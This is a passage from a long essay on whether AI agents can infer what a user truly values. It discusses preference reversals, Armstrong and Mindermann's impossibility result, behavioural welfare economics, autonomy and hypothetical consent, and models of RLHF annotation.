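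| Chose the long shot, set a higher selling price for the safe bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the safe bet, set a higher buying price for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot, set a higher buying price for the safe bet | 10 | 12 |

With selling prices, the usual reversals became a little less common but the opposite kind became more common, so total reversals rose from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the total rose from 49 to 53.

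A defender of Plott could reply that an auction corrects only the mistakes that cost people something. Suppose a bet is really worth £3 to a student, and she bids £5. If the price is £4, she overpays by £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £6, she doesn't buy, and if it is £2, she gets a bargain, so in both cases her mistake costs her nothing and she has no reason to correct it. Valuations should therefore be most accurate among people near the market price. Loomes and colleagues checked this in the 58 students whose selling prices for both bets were within 50p of the market price in the last round. Of these, 29% still showed the usual reversal and 8% the opposite one, much like the students as a whole.

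The difference may arise because the two inconsistencies have different causes. People are used to haggling, so they ask high and bid low, and a few rounds of an auction teach them that this gains them nothing. A reversal may come from the way a person works out a price, and no auction result reveals that. Loomes and colleagues also consider that preferences may be imprecise. Someone may feel the long shot is worth anywhere between £2 and £7 and the safe bet between £2.50 and £3.50. If they pick a figure at random from each range, they will often price the long shot higher, even if they would choose the safe bet. They have a preference of a sort, but no exact price for an auction to uncover.

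More practice can also make people inconsistent again. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, found that "just enough" time in repeated auctions removed the usual reversal, while further rounds produced the opposite one. They found little sign that people were following earlier prices. Instead, people lowered their bids after a bad result. These findings count against shaping as the explanation in their experiments, but they also count against Plott's account, because people who were uncovering a settled preference should have stopped changing their bids when they reached it.

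Some methods get rid of preference reversals. When experimenters use people's inconsistent answers to win money from them, people soon stop giving such answers. This consistency carries over to new bets, and even to imaginary lotteries whose prizes include seeing a grizzly bear. But people can learn to name consistent prices without learning anything about how much they would like to see a bear.

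None of these auctions let people learn from experiencing the outcomes, as the traveller does when she sits through a long wait. The students in the 2007 experiment never played their bets between rounds, so they learned about prices but not about what winning or losing felt like. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) models learning from experience and concludes that people's choices eventually become stable but don't necessarily match their true preferences. Trying something new means giving up something already known to be good, so people are less likely to find out whether they like things that are rare, expensive or unappealing at first sight.

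An online experiment, *Preference discovery* (2025), supports part of this. The researchers invented some goods, fixed how much each was worth to the participants, and gave them only initial guesses about those values. Participants learned most, but not all, of their preferences, and mostly changed their minds in the early rounds. Because the researchers set the preferences in advance, the experiment shows that people can miss a preference that exists, but not that one exists for every choice in life.

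Overall, the evidence supports Plott's view for some familiar goods and simple mistakes, but counts against it as a general account. So an agent can't treat a steady pattern of bookings as proof that it has found what the traveller wants.

### Values that change when put into words

Economists usually picture a hidden preference as a ranking. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), the philosopher Charles Taylor considered something less definite, the half-formed sense that one way of living is more worthwhile than another. He argued that putting this sense into words partly shapes it.

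One of his examples is a man of 44 who is tempted to leave his job for quite different work in Nepal. Sometimes he sees this as a brave attempt to renew himself before routine deadens him, and at other times as adolescent nonsense. The description he settles on changes what he wants and what he thinks of himself for wanting it. If he comes to see the move as courageous, for example, staying will feel like a failure of nerve.

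Taylor thought some descriptions were better than others. The man may be deceiving himself, and a better description would make more sense of what he feels. He can therefore be right or wrong about his feelings, even though they were too vague to settle on one description and change as he describes them. But he may find it hard to tell a description that fits from one that flatters him. If a persuasive friend calls the plan brave and the man warms to it, the friend is partly responsible for his agreement.

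This matters for the proposal that an agent draft a description of someone's priorities for them to correct. "You dislike wasting money" and "you put price before comfort" might fit the traveller's bookings equally well, but she could be proud of the first and a little ashamed of the second. The one she accepts may affect what she books next. A draft is probably close to a plain summary when it describes choices between lotteries with small prizes, but on larger matters it is also a suggestion about what sort of person to be.

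### When there is no ranking to find

An agent may fail to find a person's ranking of two options because the options have no ranking. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Suppose that neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as slightly better pay for the lawyer, would make it better than the other. Most people find that it doesn't. Raz concluded that the two careers are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

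Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepted that some options are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other, but argued that we can still compare them. One example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless painter. Imagine a series of painters, each very slightly better than the last, from the talentless one up to Michelangelo. It would be strange if one tiny improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. Chang called this fourth relation being "on a par".

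Other philosophers doubt that these cases show so much. Perhaps one career is better and we don't know which. Or "better" may be vague, like "bald", with no sharp boundary. The small improvement doesn't rule out either explanation, since someone who is very unsure which career is better will remain unsure after a small pay rise.

An agent would have trouble modelling a person's choices on any of these accounts. Suppose the traveller is torn between a week in Kyoto and a week's walking in Tasmania, and picks each half the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives them the same score. Now the agent finds the Kyoto trip for $100 less. With the $20 scale used for her layover, Kyoto should gain five points, and she should pick it 99% of the time. If she is still torn, the model can fit her answers only if $100 hardly matters to her, yet she would always take $100 off an identical flight.

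Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is no universal scale of value and that incommensurable values are common in everyday choices, which would limit most existing models of decision-making. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, went further and suggested that there may be "nothing to be maximized", because people have many goals that share no common measure.

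People can still prefer one such option to another. Raz thought that when reasons don't settle which option to take, people simply choose, and the clarinettist who chose music and has practised for ten years now prefers it. That preference is real, and someone could discover it by asking, but nobody could have discovered it before the choice, because the choice created it.

### What could an agent be wrong about?

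Suppose the traveller's choices imply that avoiding a four-hour layover is worth $115 to her, but when the agent asks her to name a price, she says $75. If she has a settled value *v*, we can write each answer as that value plus the error of the method:

answer when choosing = v + error of choosing

answer when pricing = v + error of pricing

Her true value might be $115, in which case pricing gives a figure $40 too low. It might also be $75, in which case choosing gives a figure $40 too high, or $95, in which case each method is off by $20. All three fit her answers, and asking more questions of both kinds would not show which is right. The agent would need some other reason to trust one method, such as knowing that she misread the price question.

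If her value is settled, a wrong figure is a measurement error, and the agent's designers can hope to correct it. If she assembles her answer from what each question brings to mind, the *v* in these equations may not exist. The agent can still accurately predict her answer when it asks in a particular way, but it cannot be accurate about what the layover is worth to her independent of how it asks, so a high score on a test of its predictions would not mean that it had succeeded.

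People can sometimes say which of their answers to trust. In an informal observation that Kahneman described to Sugden, people said whether they would buy another theatre ticket if they lost theirs, and whether they would still buy a ticket if they lost the same amount in cash on the way. People who had refused to replace the ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the cash first tended to stick with buying a ticket. Both groups seemed to think that buying a ticket better reflected what they wanted.

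The second observation came from a choice between two programmes to fight a disease. People tend to avoid a gamble when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and to accept the same gamble when they are described as deaths. When Kahneman and Tversky showed people that their two answers conflicted, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer felt more like their own. Kahneman concluded that for some choices, a person's true self "has no answer". These observations were informal, and the order in which people see their answers could influence which one they endorse. Even so, showing people a conflict and asking which answer they stand by is an easy way to find out whether they have made a correctable error or the question is still open for them.

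When people have no settled answer to a question, whoever asks it helps shape the answer they give. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accepted this role for the designers of surveys that ask the public to price things like clean air or wetlands. They wanted designers to work as architects, who help people build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover an existing one. Designers would take people through the different things at stake before asking for a figure. The quality of the result then depends on how people reached it, because there is no earlier figure to check it against.

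The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that if a patient's preferences take shape during a conversation with a doctor, the doctor's explanation helps to form them. The doctor then cannot supply only the facts and leave the values to the patient, which is how doctors often describe shared decisions. MacLean wanted doctors to recognise this and have longer, more interactive conversations without dominating them. He offered no simple rules for telling help from domination, and agents that can influence what people want face the same difficulty.

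### Made on the spot and still binding

A preference that someone has just constructed can still be real, so an agent may not replace it with something more convenient merely because it is new. Suppose the traveller's sister phones and the traveller promises to come to the wedding. The traveller made the promise on the spot, and might have promised only to think about it if her sister had phoned on a worse day, but the promise still binds her.

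But a promise binds partly because the person making it knows they are committing themselves. Someone who clicks on one of two tickets in a questionnaire may think they are reporting a taste, or just getting to the next page. The comparison with promises therefore applies best to preferences that people form as decisions, knowing the consequences. Since a promise to attend a wedding is not a promise to attend every family event, the comparison gives much less support to an agent that takes a quick answer about a four-hour layover and applies it to a twenty-hour one.

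How someone obtained a promise matters too. If the sister hides that the wedding will last a week, the traveller has a good case for going home after a day. Most of the people whom Bigman and Gray forced to choose between killing men and killing women could make a similar complaint, because the question left out the answer they would have preferred.

People can also change their preferences without anyone's permission, whereas the traveller needs her sister's permission to get out of the promise. An agent that used her $75 figure for layovers when booking last month was acting on a real preference, but if she now says $115, it has no right to hold her to the old figure.

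## Can a person's values be separated from their mistakes?

A traveller always books her flights two days before she leaves, when fares are high. If she does this because she puts off dull jobs, an agent that booked early would serve her better than one that copied her. If she does it because her plans often change, booking early would cost her money. Designers want an agent to serve a person's aims without copying their mistakes, so they need a way to tell the two apart.

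The Bradley–Terry model treats all mistakes as random noise. If someone books late ten times in a row, the late bookings don't look like noise, so an agent using this model would conclude that the person likes booking late. Researchers have dealt with some habitual errors by describing them in advance, for example by assuming that people are short-sighted in a specific way, and then looking for the wants that best explain their choices. This works only if the description is right. Ideally, an agent would work out both a person's errors and their wants from their behaviour.

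### Any want can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle both. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, scores everything the person might do by how much they want it. A planner, p, turns those scores into actions, and includes all of the person's skill, bias and bad habits. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

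p(R) = π

The agent has to infer the planner p and the reward function R from the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the agent already knows π perfectly, so watching longer would teach it nothing. Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because for any R we can define a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

Here are five explanations of the traveller's late bookings:

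| What she wants | How she turns it into bookings | What an agent serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Low fares | She puts off booking | Book early |
| Freedom to change her plans | She chooses perfectly | Wait, as she does |
| To be tied to her plans | She always picks what she wants least | Buy a nonrefundable ticket months ahead |
| Nothing | She books late whatever she wants | Anything |
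| To do exactly what she does | She takes whichever action she wants most at that moment | Copy her |

In the second and third rows, a perfectly rational person who wants R behaves exactly like a perfectly perverse person who wants the opposite, −R, and always picks what they want least.

An agent that guesses a person's values wrongly could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible outcome. It shows that whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

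Asking the traveller what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are part of her behaviour. A traveller who wanted to be tied down but acted against her own wishes would tell the agent that she loved her freedom.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The perverse traveller is hard to believe in because she seems needlessly complicated. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this principle would help separate a person's values from their mistakes. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

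Suppose that p and R are the true explanation. To build its opposite, define −p as a planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do. If we give it −R, it reverses this to R and produces the same behaviour as before. If K is the length of the shortest program, then

K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the few extra instructions needed for the reversal. The same step turns the opposite back into the original, so neither can be much simpler than the other. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person from someone who wants the reverse of everything they want.

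Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest. Any program that describes p and R can produce π by applying p to R. With a few more instructions, it can turn π into the fourth row of the table, where the traveller wants nothing and books late regardless, or the fifth, where she wants exactly what she does. These explanations are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest possible explanation.

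A sensible explanation of a person's behavior is probably much longer than an absurd one, because it has to say how large each of the person's biases is. For example, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such details, so an agent that looked for the shortest explanation would tend to choose an absurd one.

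Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language that expressed the sensible explanation in a single symbol, though only if they already knew that explanation. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture, so the appeal to simplicity fails even if sensible explanations turn out to be short.

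### The poker player who may want to lose

The same problem can arise with ordinary motives, which are easier to take seriously than perfect perversity. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and everyone else has folded. She has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has seemed confident throughout and has just raised. Alice can call, matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the pot.

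Alice may want money. Or she may want Bob, and want to lose as much as possible because she hopes a big win will put him in a good mood for later in the evening.

| | Thinks she has the better hand | Thinks Bob has the winning pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants to lose to Bob | Folds | Calls |

If she calls, she may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose, which would please him. We can't tell what she wants unless we know what she believes, and her call doesn't reveal that either. Her earlier play may not help, since she might have played hard so that Bob would enjoy beating a strong opponent. She also has good reasons not to answer honestly if we ask.

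Armstrong's online post *Figuring out what Alice wants* mostly accepts that we could learn what Alice wants by observing her for longer. We could watch how she responds when Bob flirts with her, listen to what she tells her closest friends, or see what she does after glimpsing his cards. But he argues that these observations help only because we already assume a great deal about people, such as that they are usually honest with close friends and that someone who sees a winning hand will act on what they saw. We can imagine a being that wants Bob but acts in every situation as a lover of money would. It wouldn't be human as we understand humans, but if we concluded that it wanted money, its behaviour alone could not prove us wrong.

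Armstrong calls the problem of separating values from mistakes "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People understand fairly well what others want and when they are mistaken, so they must be using assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include views about what counts as acting reasonably.

### Keeping only the rankings that survive

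Economists have a similar problem. They traditionally judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, and they infer preferences from choices. This is difficult when choices depend on details that shouldn't matter, as with the coffee mugs that owners value more highly than other people do. In one experiment, the median value was $7.12 for owners and $3.12 for other people. Economists would have to say whether the owners' value is too high or the other value is too low.

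Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to avoid answering. They describe each choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions", such as the order of a list or the time at which the person decides. These conditions may affect the choice, but an outsider judging what is good for the person ignores them. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions:

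x P* y if, in every admissible choice that includes both x and y, the person does not choose y

Take the traveller whose choices valued avoiding a four-hour layover at $115, but who named a price of $75. If we treat the form of the question as an ancillary condition, we can compare the flight that has the layover with three direct flights:

| Extra cost of the direct flight | What she prefers when choosing | What she prefers when pricing | Ranking that survives |
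|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Direct flight | Direct flight | Direct flight is better |
| $90 | Direct flight | Layover | None |
| $130 | Layover | Layover | Layover is better |

The agent can act confidently in the first and last rows, but the method gives no ranking in the middle row. Asking in more ways can remove rankings but never add them. For example, if a third kind of question put the value at $140, the last row would also become unranked.

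The method's rankings can never form a circle, as a person's choices sometimes do. They also never place an option below another in a set if the person would choose it from that set under some admissible condition. Bernheim and Rangel proved that no other rule with this second property can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that their approach leaves some cases ambiguous. For example, a shopper might choose strawberry jam over any single alternative, but take nothing when faced with thirty flavours. We could say that taking nothing is best, since that is what the shopper did, or that strawberry jam is best, since the shopper picks it whenever the choice is not overwhelming. Bernheim and Rangel allow both judgments. An economist comparing policies can report that the evidence is ambiguous, but an agent booking a flight has to do something, even if it only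 asks the traveller again.

The method also requires someone to judge which choices are admissible. If the designers conclude that the traveller misread the question about price and exclude her answer, the middle row of the table changes to "direct flight is better". Bernheim and Rangel permit such exclusions, but want people to state them openly and justify them by objective criteria where possible.

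An analyst also has to separate the options from the conditions under which a person chooses. If every detail counted as part of the option, a flight at the top of a list would be a different option from the same flight at the bottom, no option would ever appear twice, and nobody could learn anything from past choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if someone else made the decision. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses it, so it belongs to the option. The moment at which a person decides is part of the act of choosing, so it is an ancillary condition.

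Even with this rule, people will disagree about which choices to exclude. In one field experiment, workers choosing snacks for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch. Some people would say that hunger distorted the afternoon choices, and others that someone who has just eaten forgets how good a chocolate bar can be. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar disagreement about choices made in advance, and conclude that choices alone can't resolve it.

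### Reconstructing the choice without the bias

Many economists want a complete ranking of a person's options, so they try to work out what the person would have chosen without making a mistake. Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein use the standard of what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification.

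Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed one of the most detailed methods for separating a person's values from their mistakes. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about risky treatments. The answers are inconsistent, and the doctor can't ask again. The doctor fits a model to the answers that allows for common biases, such as giving small risks too much weight, then removes the biases and chooses a treatment based on the values that remain.

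Suppose the patient's answers fit someone who treats a 1% risk of death as though it were 5%. The doctor would keep the values the patient placed on living and dying but correct the risk to 1%.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, deny that this corrects an error. The patient learned from the survey that the risk was 1% and would have said so if asked, so there was no false belief to correct. The patient may have cared a lot about the difference between a small risk and none. The model shows only that people choose as if they misjudged the odds, not that they reason that way.

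Infante and colleagues think that purification depends on the idea that each person is a rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that psychology provides no evidence for such an agent. The theories that best explain why people's choices change with the setting are based on things like attention, and don't assume a hidden set of correct preferences.

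"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle how much a small pleasure is worth compared with a small gain in health. If they don't, he has no reason to resist his inclination to take whatever is at the front, and he can do so without making any mistake. We could therefore remove all of Joe's errors and still not find a fixed preference for fruit or cake.

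It can still make sense to call some choices mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical electricity. In that case, we can assume that everyone wants to pay less, and we can check which tariff is cheaper. We have no similar way to decide whether Joe should have cake.

They would also let the doctor adjust the unconscious patient's answers to fit a model, as long as the doctor admitted doing so and didn't claim to have found preferences that were there all along. Similarly, a researcher who maps unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address, even though some have two and others have none. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend their method in this modest way.

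### Replies to the critics

Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids much of this criticism because they make no claim about hidden preferences. They respect choices "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) responds to Sugden's wider criticisms of the field and identifies limitations in the alternative he proposes, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people.

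Hausman defended a limited form of purification. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we have evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. This inference doesn't require us to imagine a separate person inside Joe, and he can confirm or dispute it.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that Joe's regrets may depend on the setting too. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had left his money at home and could afford only the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted in the cafeteria that he couldn't buy the cake. If we count only the regret he feels at the mirror, we are already assuming that he sees things more clearly there.

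This reply is convincing if Joe is torn in this way, but some people regret a habit in every situation. If a smoker wants to quit when buying cigarettes, when smoking them and again the next morning, we have much better evidence of a mistake than we do in Joe's case.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification on different grounds, arguing that it can rely on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of on how the person reasons. We could then see purified preferences as a standard for Joe to meet, without supposing that they already exist inside him.

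In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to have consistent preferences, but denies that this determines which ones. Suppose you are choosing between a small flat near work and a large one near the countryside. You prefer the first after a bad commute and the second after seeing pictures of meadows. Consistency may require you to settle on one, but either choice would be consistent, and your existing desires may not favour one over the other. Until you settle, there may be no fact about which flat is better for you by your own standards, and anyone who gives a precise answer is adding a judgement of their own.

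Thoma suspects that the values economists add are seldom arbitrary. Writers on nudging tend to assume that people really want the healthier option, and the method for correcting risky choices pushes people towards risk neutrality. These may be good things to favour, but those people did not choose them. Thoma thinks economists can either accept incomplete rankings like Bernheim and Rangel's, or add other values openly and under democratic control.

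### Who decides what counts as an error?

Armstrong and Mindermann started from a theorem about machines and the economists from puzzles about shoppers, but they reached much the same conclusion. Nobody can separate a person's values from their errors without assuming something about what counts as an error. Some of these assumptions are factual, such as how much people usually remember. Others are about what people ought to do, such as whether they should give a 1% risk exactly a hundredth of the weight they give a certainty. Designers who don't choose these assumptions deliberately still adopt the ones built into the model they pick.

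One possible source of assumptions is the judgments people already share. For example, nearly everyone agrees that alcohol impairs judgment and that an irrelevant number shouldn't affect what we pay for chocolate. Armstrong's post proposes that AI systems learn the assumptions people use to interpret one another and use them to infer each person's values.

But people agree less about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found Americans and Indians explaining the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Shared judgment can also be unfair to unusual people. If the traveller enjoys long waits in airports, most people would wrongly attribute her bookings to carelessness.

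A reader of *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised the more basic objection that the assumptions people use are no easier to identify than their values. We would have to infer those assumptions from behaviour too, and the same theorem would apply. The reader also didn't want an AI system to act on someone's current opinion of what another person values, since that opinion could easily be wrong.

Armstrong agreed that the two problems were equally hard, but thought both could be solved by looking inside the mind as well as at behaviour. Suppose two poker programs both fold a hand. One estimates its chance of winning and calls only if the chance is high, while the other calls only if it is low. Their code suggests that the first is built to win and the second to lose. Armstrong hopes to find something similar in people, who imagine possible situations and label some as better than others. The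 reader found this promising but doubted that neuroscience could do it soon. When someone imagines how a friend would feel, for instance, a scanner would have to tell the friend's likes and dislikes from the person's own. Even with a perfect scanner, somebody would still have to assume that these labels are what the person values.

The other possible source is the person. People do correct themselves, and this gives them a say that shared judgment does not. The statistician Leonard Savage left a well-known example. He considered two choices between gambles, which he later rewrote as a lottery with 100 tickets:

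| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. This is odd because, as the table shows, within each pair tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so they give him no reason to prefer either. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage decided that he would rather keep a sure $500,000 than risk it for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He switched to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

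But he could have become just as consistent by switching to Gamble 2. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with how he made up his mind, but they doubt it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Others don't think there is an error at all. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the same puzzle, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

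A person's own corrections are therefore good evidence only when they are stable. An agent could check this by applying Bernheim and Rangel's test to the corrections themselves. If the traveller forgets that her flight crosses the date line, she will call it a mistake whether the agent asks her at home or at the airport, before or after the trip, so the agent can safely correct it. Joe would call eating the cake a mistake when he is looking in the mirror but not when he is in the cafeteria, so an agent helping him with lunch should not treat it as one.

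Someone still has to decide which settings count in the test, and most people would leave out any in which the traveller is drunk. She could make some of these decisions herself, for example by telling the agent to query anything she books after midnight. Infante and colleagues would point out that her choice of rule may also depend on her mood, which is a good reason not to treat it as proof of what she really wants. But a rule she makes for herself does not have to reveal what she really wants, and she knows about it and can change it, unlike a rule that the designers built in.

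## Does acting on inferred values respect a person's autonomy?

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to question anything she books after midnight. A second agent works out the same rule from her past regrets and starts questioning her late bookings on its own. Both agents treat her the same way, but only the first carries out a decision she made. Whether this difference matters depends on what autonomy requires.

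### The last word and a life of one's own

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that autonomy covers two separate concerns. One, which he calls sovereignty, is having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide. For example, his daughter worries about his health and sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner. If he insists that it is his body and he wants the salt, and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though nothing he cares about deeply is at stake.

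The other concern is non-alienation, which means living by one's own values. Enoch imagines unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. If awake, one would refuse because of her religious commitments as a Christian Scientist, and another because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that doctors may clearly treat the frightened patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. The frightened patient finds the fear in himself and may wish to be rid of it, whereas the Christian Scientist's faith is part of how she understands herself, so treating her is an attack on who she is.

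Enoch concludes that the difference between the patients depends on how deeply each is committed to what lies behind the refusal. He rejects the simpler explanation that it depends on what each would choose if fully rational, because full rationality might remove the Christian Scientist's faith as well as the other patient's fear. He also rejects the explanation that it depends on how each would feel on waking, because the difference seems to remain even if the Christian Scientist would be glad to be alive.

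Acting on an accurate inference can serve a person's non-alienation while bypassing her sovereignty. The agent that bought the right ticket without consulting the traveller gave her a journey that fitted her values, but didn't let her make the final decision. Enoch sees the same gap in politics, where a dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. A later article, *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (Enoch, 2022), describes an autonomous life as one shaped by a person's own values and choices. An agent that infers well can act on those values without leaving the choices to the person.

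On this view, getting someone's values right is part of respecting their autonomy, as well as a way of serving them well. But correctly predicting what the person would say isn't enough. The agent could predict the frightened patient's refusal perfectly and still miss that he doesn't endorse the refusal.

### "She would have agreed"

The usual defence of acting without asking someone is that they would have agreed. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and many distrust it. Enoch, adapting a remark by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, explains the worry that hypothetical consent is "no consent at all" rather than a weaker form of it. Consent can make an act permissible, but only when someone actually gives it.

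A separate objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. Enoch sets out the argument in steps, which for an unconscious patient who would have welcomed a transfusion run roughly as follows:

1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. The patient would have consented because she wants to live, loves her family and has work to finish.
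3. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of those reasons.
4. So the patient's hypothetical consent does nothing to justify it.

Enoch accepts the first three steps for the sake of argument but rejects the last. He compares consent to solubility. Different substances may dissolve in water because of different physical structures, but a biologist may need to know only that a substance dissolves. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of love of life, fear of death or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in any of these cases, what matters to the doctor is that she would have agreed.

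This reply leaves open whether hypothetical consent matters. Enoch argues that the answer depends on why actual consent matters in a given case. Hypothetical consent can sometimes replace it if the reason is that people should live by their own values, but not if the reason is that the decision belongs to the person, because she hasn't made the decision. In his clearest example, someone has refused sex, and what they would have said in other circumstances doesn't make it permissible to go ahead.

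Hypothetical consent can also make a wrong less serious without justifying it. An agent that books a flight without asking probably wrongs the traveller less if it books the one they would have chosen.

### What does an answer authorise?

The traveller has usually given the agent at least a few answers. Companies train AI systems on similar answers from annotators, the people who compare a system's outputs. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have.

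Under the *extension* model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, an early system trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. Under the *evidence* model, annotators help designers find out things such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Under the *authority* model, annotators decide what the system should do. Coyne's example is jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups of people, and in what proportions, will decide whether a comment is toxic.

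Evidence gives designers a reason to believe something, which may help them work out what to do, whereas authority gives them a reason to act on an annotator's answer even if they think it is mistaken. Coyne thinks no single annotator has authority merely by doing the job. A group might have authority if its members are representative of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound by them.

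Coyne does not discuss an agent that serves one person, so applying his models to the traveller goes beyond his argument. She needs no such credentials, because it is her money and her journey. Under the extension model, the agent also takes the annotators' place and the traveller takes the designers'.

| Model | For a company training an AI system | For the traveller and her agent |
|---|---|---|
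| Extension | Annotators imitate the designers, who may overrule them | The agent imitates the traveller, who may overrule it |
| Evidence | Answers help designers learn a fact | Her answers help the agent learn what she values, and it may discount an answer if it has better evidence |
| Authority | Answers settle what the system should do | Her answer settles what the agent may do, even if it had predicted another |

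When the traveller picks the ticket without the four-hour layover in a questionnaire, her choice is evidence of how much she minds waiting. If she makes the same choice on a booking page, she has also decided which ticket to buy. In neither case has she decided how much the agent may spend to avoid a 20-hour layover. The agent may have a good estimate of what she would pay, and more comparisons would improve it, but even a precise estimate is evidence about her rather than a decision she has made.

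Someone could object that decisions often apply to more than the case at hand. If she tells a human assistant "not that one, the wait's too long", she expects the assistant to skip a similar flight tomorrow. But she knows she is giving an instruction, and both of them understand roughly how far it extends. A person can also set a general rule, or tell the agent to use its judgment. In all of these cases, she has given an instruction or permission that covers situations she was never asked about. Her answers to comparisons then help the agent use that permission well. Authority and evidence can be coherently combined, and Coyne thinks they can usually coexist. He cites the philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, whose verdict we have reason to accept both because of how its members were chosen and because juries tend to find the truth.

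The wording of a question can make clear how the answer will be used. Coyne contrasts asking whether most people would find an output offensive with asking whether the system should be able to produce it. The first question asks for evidence, while the second makes clear to people what their answers are for. Similarly, an agent could ask the traveller "Which of these do you prefer?" or "Which should I book, now and whenever this comes up?" Only the second question gives her a reason to think about later trips before she answers.

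Coyne also warns that companies can appear to hand over responsibility while keeping control. An agent's designers could do this to a single user. If the traveller complains about paying $400 to avoid a long wait, the company might reply that the agent followed her preferences, even though the designers chose the formula that turned her answers about shorter waits into that figure.

Sometimes there may be no fact for a person's answers to reveal. Coyne rejects the evidence model for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the answer. The traveller torn between Kyoto and Tasmania may be in a similar position. If the choice is to be hers, she has to make it or ask someone else to make it.

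### The case for acting on inferences

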